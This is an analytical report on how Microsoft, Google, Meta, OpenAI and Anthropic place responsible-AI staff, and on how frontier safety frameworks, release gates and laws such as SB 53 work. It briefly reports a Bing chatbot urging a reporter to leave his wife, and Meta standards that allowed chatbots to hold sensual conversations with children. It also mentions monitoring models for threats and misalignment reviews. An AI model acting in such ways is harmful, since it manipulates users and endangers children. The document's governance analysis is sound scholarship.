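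But more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, reported that companies gave responsible-AI work low priority. Responsible-AI staff still had to fit their tests into timetables and budgets set by product teams, and often had time only for a superficial evaluation. Companies had built more of the structure that the earlier interviewees wanted, but review boards, where they existed, often lacked clear authority or a place in the normal development process.

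The 120 studies are weaker evidence than they appear because they tend to recruit the same kinds of people and ask them about obstacles, so they share a bias. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, although they would have little incentive to conclude that companies neglect this work. Few of the studies focused on generative AI, and the review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

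Product staff agree with parts of this account. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who built recommendation systems at seven large technology companies. The interviewers asked about everyday work before mentioning fairness, to learn how large a part it played without prompting. The engineers said they lacked time for fairness and struggled to find a common language with the legal and fairness teams. Some of the friction therefore came from confusion, which someone who could explain each team's terms to the others could reduce.

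Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied people who had no special interest in ethics. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023, and interviewed five people. A central governance team had written templates, training and step-by-step instructions, but the data scientists largely ignored them, so this service arrangement had almost no influence. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness because they didn't help with her immediate task. Another said she would use the templates only if she had to, and a third team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients.

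A requirement alone might only have produced more forms to fill in. Nahar and colleagues tested another approach with 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already keen on responsible AI. They used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm caused by the kind of system each person worked on. Participants who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found more kinds of harm. The experiment measured attention only during a study session, so it can't show whether anyone later changed a product. The results suggest that a central team should send engineers examples from their own work instead of general principles.

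Earlier involvement also seems feasible. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked professional AI developers to compare product ideas before choosing which to build, and to consider ethical risk along with cost, feasibility and demand. The developers were willing to do so, but said they didn't often come up with new product ideas. A safety engineer who joins a product team may therefore still arrive after somebody else has decided what to build.

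### Who agrees to an interview

People who volunteer to talk about ethics at work probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be more frustrated. If 30% of a hypothetical company's ethics staff felt powerless, and they were three times as likely as the others to agree to an interview, they would make up 56% of the sample. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since everyone they recruited had already worked on fairness.

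The interviews may also understate the problems. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and those with the worst stories may have had the most to fear. Interviews are therefore better evidence of how problems arise than of how common they are. The account of the privacy questionnaire, for example, would be useful even if the events it describes happened at only one company. None of these studies compared similar teams that were placed differently, so they can't show that moving the ethics staff would have given them more influence. Records of what particular companies did can at least show what happened after a move.

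### Microsoft's rules and the people who explained them

Microsoft used to have two kinds of responsible-AI team. Its Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. A separate team called ethics and society helped product groups apply the rules. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, which left about seven. It kept the central office but eliminated the rest of the ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, as the newsletter Platformer reported that month.

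Microsoft kept its rules but removed a service that had made them easier to use. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them. The former employee had obvious reasons to say this, but Nahar and colleagues' account of the ignored templates suggests that the need was real.

Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which a Microsoft vice president told the team that its work was moving into the product groups. He also said that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Both could be reasons for the change. In its public statement, Microsoft gave only the first kind of reason, saying that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product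 teams and its central office. The recording is stronger evidence than either side's later account because the vice president was talking to staff, not the press.

The team had also warned that Microsoft's image generator could imitate living artists so closely that it might damage their livelihoods, and suggested blocking prompts that named them. Employees told Platformer that the company tested the product in several countries without blocking those prompts. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the warning.

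Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, when the team was down to about seven people. Within days the chatbot had told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The team's smaller size may not have been the cause, since Microsoft said the trouble came from very long conversations, which it hadn't expected people to have, and a team of 30 might not have expected them either.

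Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer outside the formal responsible AI teams, tested the company's image generator in his own time and found in December 2023 that it would produce violent and sexual images. He reported this internally and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, but the company kept it on sale. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, and CNBC reported his concerns. Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts he had used. The team responsible for the product could have fixed the fault, but Microsoft acted only after the publicity, much as Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had described in 2019.

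By its own count, Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, 129 of them full-time. A year later it had more than 400, over half of them full-time. These figures contradict the idea that Microsoft simply abandoned the work, but they don't show whether the new staff had as much influence as the old team. An engineer in a product group can be one of the 400 and still report to someone whose main concern is the launch date.

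### Google from the Ethical AI team to DeepMind

Google's best-known dispute was over the right to publish. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an Ethical AI team inside Google's research division, so the team reported to the people whose models it sometimes criticised. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She listed conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, while she said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the division, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

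In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI researchers under a single vice president, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. It dismissed Mitchell the next day, saying that she had broken its security rules by copying confidential documents. Axios had reported that she was searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Croak later announced plans to double the ethics research staff to 200, but the division still controlled publication. An outside audience may be the main source of influence for a research team with no veto, and this team had just learned that its managers could take that audience away.

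When Google was preparing its chatbot Bard in early 2023, some of the staff who reviewed its products concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led the review team, had overruled them. Gennai said that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, the reviewers could advise on the release but not stop it. Some of the 18 current and former employees Bloomberg spoke to said that managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products.

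Google changed the arrangement twice in 2024. In January, Wired reported that Google was splitting up Gennai's team and moving reviewers into trust and safety, the department that handles abuse of its services. In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the responsible-AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams went to the central trust and safety department. He said Google would also standardise its launch requirements and invest more in testing.

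The announcement came after Google stopped its Gemini model from producing pictures of people in February 2024, because it had drawn historical figures such as German soldiers of the Second World War with implausibly varied ethnic backgrounds. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. The fault came partly from an attempt to make the product fairer. This favours putting responsible-AI staff close to model builders, because the builders could have told the staff how the adjustment would affect other requests. It also shows that giving such staff more influence doesn't guarantee a better product.

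As of 2025, Google DeepMind combined embedded and separate safety work. Its report on the Gemini 2.5 models describes two sets of safety tests. Developers run one while improving a model, and a group outside the development team runs the other to inform decisions about release. That group keeps its test data hidden from the developers, as McGregor and Hostetler recommended, and gives them only general findings. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired in 2025 by its chief operating officer and its vice president of responsibility, and a separate council for the risks of more powerful AI, led by one of the company's founders.

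This gives the evaluators some independence from the people who train the model, though not from the company that wants to sell it. Outsiders can see only some of the results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, after complaints that the report was missing. The company said it had tested the model and that the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking a promise to be open about such tests. The late report makes the evaluators' influence harder to check, though it doesn't mean that they were late or that anybody ignored them.

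Publication remained a source of friction. Current and former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the laboratory had slowed its approval process, with a six-month wait for some papers on generative AI. The stated concern was now mostly that papers could help competitors. DeepMind's safety researchers may be closer to the models than Gebru's team was, but they still need the company's permission to tell outsiders about problems with them.

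### Meta's scattered teams

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which had tried to limit election misinformation and incitement on the site. Time later reported that the team's members had taken an oath to put the public's interest ahead of Facebook's. Facebook moved them into other parts of a larger integrity organisation. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, said that Facebook hadn't disbanded the team and wanted to apply the team's methods to other subjects, such as health.

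Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team and later gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and the press, said the breakup convinced her that Facebook wouldn't spend what was needed to keep the site from being dangerous. Supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol five weeks after the breakup. An internal analysis that BuzzFeed News published in April 2021 found that Facebook had acted piecemeal against the groups organising around the false claim of a stolen election, because its policies dealt better with individual posts and fake accounts than with a movement of real people. That gap in the policies may have existed before the breakup, so the timing is weak evidence that the breakup caused the piecemeal response.

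After renaming itself Meta in 2021, Facebook dispersed its AI ethics staff in stages. In June 2022 it moved the Responsible AI team into a department for social impact. That September it closed a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, who had advised product groups on possible harms, according to the Wall Street Journal. In November 2023 it split up the Responsible AI team. Most members went to the group building generative AI products and the others to AI infrastructure. Meta said that this would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

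The old Responsible AI team may not have been much of a loss. Business Insider had reported earlier in 2023 that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before acting on its ideas. Layoffs had also reduced it to what one account called a shell. If so, embedding could have given the remaining staff more influence on daily work, though it also removed a unit that could take its own position.

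In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about those passages, said they were mistakes and removed them. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist. Nobody outside Meta can say whether a separate Responsible AI team would have objected, or whether anyone would have listened.

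### Automating the gate

Meta also changed its reviews of new features, which were a much firmer arrangement. A 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to assess the privacy risks of every new or altered product before launch. Human reviewers did much of this work, and product teams couldn't release a feature until the reviewers had approved it.

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team would have to confirm it had met before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complicated problems. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive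 areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, who ran Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Another former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. Both may have had reason to defend human reviewers, but their argument is sound because the automated decision can only be as good as the product team's answers. The people who want the launch supply that information themselves, whereas factories in Gujarat needed a cooperative auditor to report a false reading.

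Meta also has a reasonable case for automating reviews. If reviewers approve thousands of trivial changes by hand, they have less time for the dangerous ones, and product teams may start to see the review as unnecessary. Software also applies a rule the same way every time. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automation had made reviews more consistent and reliable. To test that claim, Meta could have human reviewers assess a random sample of the automated approvals without seeing the system's decision, and publish how often they disagree.

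The review survived in some form because the law required it. The civic integrity, Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams had no such protection, so Meta could dissolve them whenever its priorities changed. This fits Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, which found that regulation, even before it takes effect, is one of the most effective arguments for spending money on responsible AI. But the settlement with the Federal Trade Commission hasn't stopped Meta from changing who does the checking. The data scientist who added fairness questions to a privacy form had found a way to reach every product team, but if the form is automated, teams can fill it in without anybody reading their answers.

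### What "closer to the product" leaves out

Microsoft, Google and Meta all justified moving responsible-AI staff by saying, in different ways, that the work belongs near the people who build the products. Experts often want a central team as well. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, 11 of 12 panellists favoured a central team that sets standards, along with people across the company who apply them. The panel was produced with a consulting firm, and its findings are opinions, not measurements of what works. Google's arrangement after 2024 comes closest to this combination. Microsoft kept its central team and said that product groups would do the rest, while Meta dispersed its central AI ethics team.

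Embedding responsible AI staff in product teams can be a real improvement or a way to close a team without saying so, and the announcements read the same in both cases. They would be more informative if the companies stated who sets the transferred staff's pay and who hears their objections. JP Morgan's risk managers also reported to a boss outside the business, but none of these announcements described a similar arrangement for the staff who moved.

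The timing makes cause and effect harder to separate. Microsoft, Google and Meta together announced more than 40,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, so product teams shrank too, and the companies were rushing to compete with ChatGPT. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, attributes the trouble more to commercial pressure weakening existing safeguards than to missing structures. If that is right, a company under the same pressure could have kept every team in place and still launched just as fast.

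## Written rules that make safety a condition of release

Meta kept its privacy review because the law required it. For catastrophic risks, the leading AI developers have tried to bind themselves by each publishing a document, usually called a frontier safety framework. It names dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by then. A company that follows its framework makes safety a precondition for release. How strict that precondition is depends on who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability, what happens if the safeguards aren't ready, and who may change the threshold.

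### Three release gates

OpenAI's rules set two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. When OpenAI adopted this version of the rules in 2025, it explained that the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and tells the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership then decides, and the board can reverse its decision.

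Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the higher level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI has described since are mostly additions, such as introducing safety cases and training its most advanced models without live internet access, though it looks bad to rewrite a rule in the same weeks as first applying its strictest part. Much also depends on who reads the safety cases, since the RAF Nimrod that exploded in 2006 had one too.

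Google DeepMind's equivalent of a High rating is a "critical capability level". Before Google can broadly deploy a model that reaches one, a designated internal body must approve a safety case, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its Frontier Safety Framework to extend safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, judged the April 2026 version an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. It also noted that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

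| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The calendar (every three to six months), or a much more capable model | High capability before release, Critical capability during development | A critical capability level |
| Who tests | Anthropic's own experts, sometimes with outsiders | OpenAI's research and safety staff | The developers, and a separate group outside the development team |
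| Who advises | Employees who criticise the draft report, and sometimes outside reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Who can override | The board, which usually hears afterwards | The board | Google's own leaders |
| Who can change the rule | The board, after consulting a trust, when the chief executive and the officer propose it | The leadership, with the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Google |

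OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026, so the team is no longer among the company's testers.

None of the three companies lets its safety team decide alone, so releases aren't controlled by a team that loses nothing from delay. But the people who decide are also responsible for revenue, so none has the neutral judge that Dewatripont and Tirole's system of advocates needs.

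### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail about who is responsible for what. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic doesn't delay model releases until the next report, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

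The Responsible Scaling Officer has broad formal authority to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, review major contracts, monitor whether safety work has enough resources and settle unclear points in the policy. NASA's safety staff had none of these powers before *Challenger*. However, the same officer interprets the rules and decides whether a model satisfies them.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone in that position is unlikely to lack information about the models, as many safety offices in the accident inquiries did. But he also helped lead the research that a strict reading of the policy would slow.

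The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the two executives. Anthropic set up the Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company, to help hold it to its mission. The board and the Trust normally see a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. Their explicit approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that other companies are creating anyway. Requiring more approval in this case is sensible, since a company in a race can nearly always make that claim.

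In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

At least 200 ordinary employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports doesn't work for the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Every year or so, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were good, so it could miss a mistake like the one that destroyed the Titan rocket after quality staff verified that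 a form had all its signatures.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to explain

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Later editions were less strict. By May 2025, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the required safeguards weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were.

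Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It says the goals on its published safety roadmap are targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, because nobody could predict years ahead which tests and safeguards would matter.

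The first argument has some force. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, a four-week delay was worth $24m to everyone combined, but part of that gain would disappear if customers spent the month using a rival's more dangerous model. But a company can use this argument at any time, and the company itself judges how dangerous its rivals are. Anthropic has tried to limit this by keeping some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it will match its competitors' safeguards if all of them can make a strong case for safety. In a close race, neither condition is likely to hold. OpenAI's framework makes a similar exception. It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the risk has changed and publicly acknowledges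 what it is doing. If each company is willing to be strict only when the others are, none will be strict until one of them acts first.

Some revisions were awkwardly timed. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Earlier, in May 2025, it narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before first applying the standard to a new model. Neither change proves bad faith, since a company learns most about a rule when it is about to apply it. But if the company can change a condition at that point, setting it in advance loses much of its value.

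Other revisions seem to be sensible maintenance. In 2024, the company admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and extended the interval to six months. The short deadline had forced staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Rae would call that frequent testing clutter. Some changes in 2026 tightened the policy, including the trust's new powers and a duty to disclose every redaction in the public reports. The number of revisions is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy has become stricter or looser.

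The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, highlighted weakened commitments in its summer 2026 index. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so its grades aren't neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing successive editions of the frameworks.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a similar complaint about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and a reply from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Those decisions are stronger evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety than that the policy binds them, because leaders who care would have made some of the same choices without a policy, and their successors might not make them.

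### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The best test so far of whether the policy constrains Anthropic is its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models improve themselves quickly enough, every other danger on the list could arrive before anyone is ready for it. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

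At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years on the old trend. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year multiplies "effective scale", a combined measure of computing power and better methods, by 9, so a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 9², or 81.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the private report's figures implied a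 factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

In Anthropic's example, a factor of two would multiply effective scale by 81 in a year, while a factor of 1.97 would multiply it by about 76. Nobody can measure progress that precisely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's separate estimate for October, which put progress at about twice its earlier speed, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Across that range, effective scale would multiply by anywhere from 17 to 729 in a year. Whether a threshold of exactly two has been met therefore depends less on the measurement than on the person who interprets it, who at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer.

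METR, an outside organization, had already reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR argued that the company's reasoning missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research, which was the possibility that mattered in November.

Anthropic changed its account twice in about two weeks in the documents it filed with US regulators before its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy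 page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so the disclosure is at least partly due to securities law.

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop training or selling anything. Under the edition in force in 2025, "dramatic acceleration" of AI research called at a minimum for security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing the models. Under Version 3.4, security of roughly that strength is a recommendation for the industry. The company's own plan at the threshold is to:

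- run ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models
- examine Claude systematically for dangerous tendencies
- make its own staff and tools better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- publish its findings, subject to outside review

These steps are useful, and Anthropic was already taking several of them. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached its goal for testing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in October, almost three months early. So the threshold has some influence on what safety staff work on and when, as one would want from a service arrangement. But it doesn't work as a precondition, because it never requires work to wait.

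The requirement for outside review is also unclear. A full review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The company says that it met this threshold through expected progress, but the safety document for its newest model, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met it. On a narrow reading, none of its models is highly capable, so no review is compulsory. The chief executive and the officer could still commission one, and the trust could demand one.

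Anthropic's supporters can reply that it did give outsiders access, and that stopping work because of an early warning might have set it back a lot for little benefit when METR itself judged the July risk to be low. METR also gained better terms over the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it removed nothing. For the research on acceleration, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative.

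Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. His two reasons, safety and commercial sensitivity, both favour secrecy, so an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. There is a further conflict of interest, because the people who decide whether the acceleration has become dangerous also promised it to shareholders. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals otherwise.

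There is more evidence for OpenAI's gate. The company said in November that it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A costly delay is better evidence than the wording of a policy, although outsiders can't tell whether the framework or embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in caused it. The delay also weakens the claim that no company can slow down unless its rivals do.

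### Three lines of responsibility

Banks and insurers often divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The first line is the people who take risks in their daily work, such as traders or loan officers, and their managers. The second is specialists who set limits, advise the first line and check its decisions. The third is internal audit, which examines both and reports to the board, so that the board doesn't have to rely on the executives it supervises.

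Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Researchers and product teams would form the first line and own the risks they create. Specialists in risk management, compliance and similar fields would form the second, and internal auditors the third. He expected the company to find risks that nobody was covering, its safety practices to work better, and its directors to oversee management more effectively. The Titan rocket's untested flight data were a risk that nobody was covering.

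In this scheme, an embedded safety engineer belongs to the first line and a central safety unit to the second. A company that follows the model therefore needs both, rather than choosing between them, as well as auditors who belong to neither. The model also makes it easier to spot jobs that span more than one line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, as a first-line manager would. The officer also maintains the policy, which is second-line work, and receives reports of violations, which an auditor might do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a pure second line, because it makes recommendations and the leadership decides.

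In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett warned that internal auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious in AI because few people understand how to test a model for deception, and most of them already work for the developers.

Banks' experience with the three lines is a reason for more caution. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities were blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's decision to measure how senior and well paid a bank's risk officer was, not just whether it had one. An AI developer could also set up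 all three lines formally and still leave the first in control.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union's code of practice comes close to writing the three lines into regulation. It has separate roles for owning, monitoring and auditing risk, which match the three lines, and a board committee above them. Under the code's standard definition, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, so a chief science officer couldn't fill that role.

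The code also allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and the company must set out beforehand how it will make that judgment. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before the model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the Act since August 2026. The main weakness is that each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The AI Office can object to a poor definition, provided that it has enough experts to recognise one.

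California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers of the largest models with revenue above $500m a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could create a catastrophic risk
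- how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- the internal governance that ensures people follow the framework
- how the company uses outside assessors

If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it.

The law doesn't specify where safety staff should sit or whether any of them should have a veto. It mostly turns a company's own promises into legal duties, with a penalty of up to $1m for each violation. In the invented launch, where delay cost $10m a week, $1m would cover about 17 hours of delay. Bad publicity or a series of violations could cost much more, but the fine alone wouldn't make a product head wait four weeks for a test.

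Such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Calvin complained that this document is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If he is right, the company can most easily abandon its strictest rules.

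SB 53 may help safety staff more through its whistleblower protections. If employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks report a serious danger to the authorities, the company can't punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their officers and directors about its reports at least every quarter. These routes matter especially for embedded staff, who can use them to report a danger without going through the manager who sets their pay. The law would have given some protection to the man who told Ali and colleagues that he had left his job because he expected to become an unprotected whistleblower, provided that he worked on catastrophic risk at a company it covers.

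### Microsoft's two orders to choose security

Microsoft has twice ordered its staff to put security before features, 22 years apart. Computer security is a useful comparison with AI safety because it also protects customers from rare harm, delays launches and has no visible result when it works. The two differ in that security flaws are common enough to count, and engineers can usually fix them once they know about them.

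In January 2002, after a series of worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told all employees to choose security whenever they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems. Windows developers stopped work on new features for about two months to look for flaws. In 2004, Microsoft made a set of security practices compulsory. A central security team assigned an adviser to each product team, and products had to pass the central team's final review before release. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 needed far fewer serious security bulletins than its predecessor had over a similar period.

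The effect didn't last, or at least didn't extend to everything Microsoft built later. In 2014 the company broke up its Trustworthy Computing group, which had led the effort, and moved the staff into its cloud division and legal department. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and the State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did.

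The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The board also concluded that the company had drifted away from Gates's instruction. As in the Navy before its 1985 reforms, nobody had withdrawn the rule. The board criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months, and recommended that the company's leaders consider delaying new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

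A June 2024 ProPublica report suggests how an instruction can go unheeded. Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, had warned colleagues for years about a weakness in how customers' employees logged in to their accounts. He said that product managers resisted a fix, partly because admitting the flaw could have hurt Microsoft's chances of winning government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack. Harris gives one side of the dispute, and Microsoft said that it took every security report seriously. By his account, he had the information and some independence, and lacked only the authority to make anyone act.

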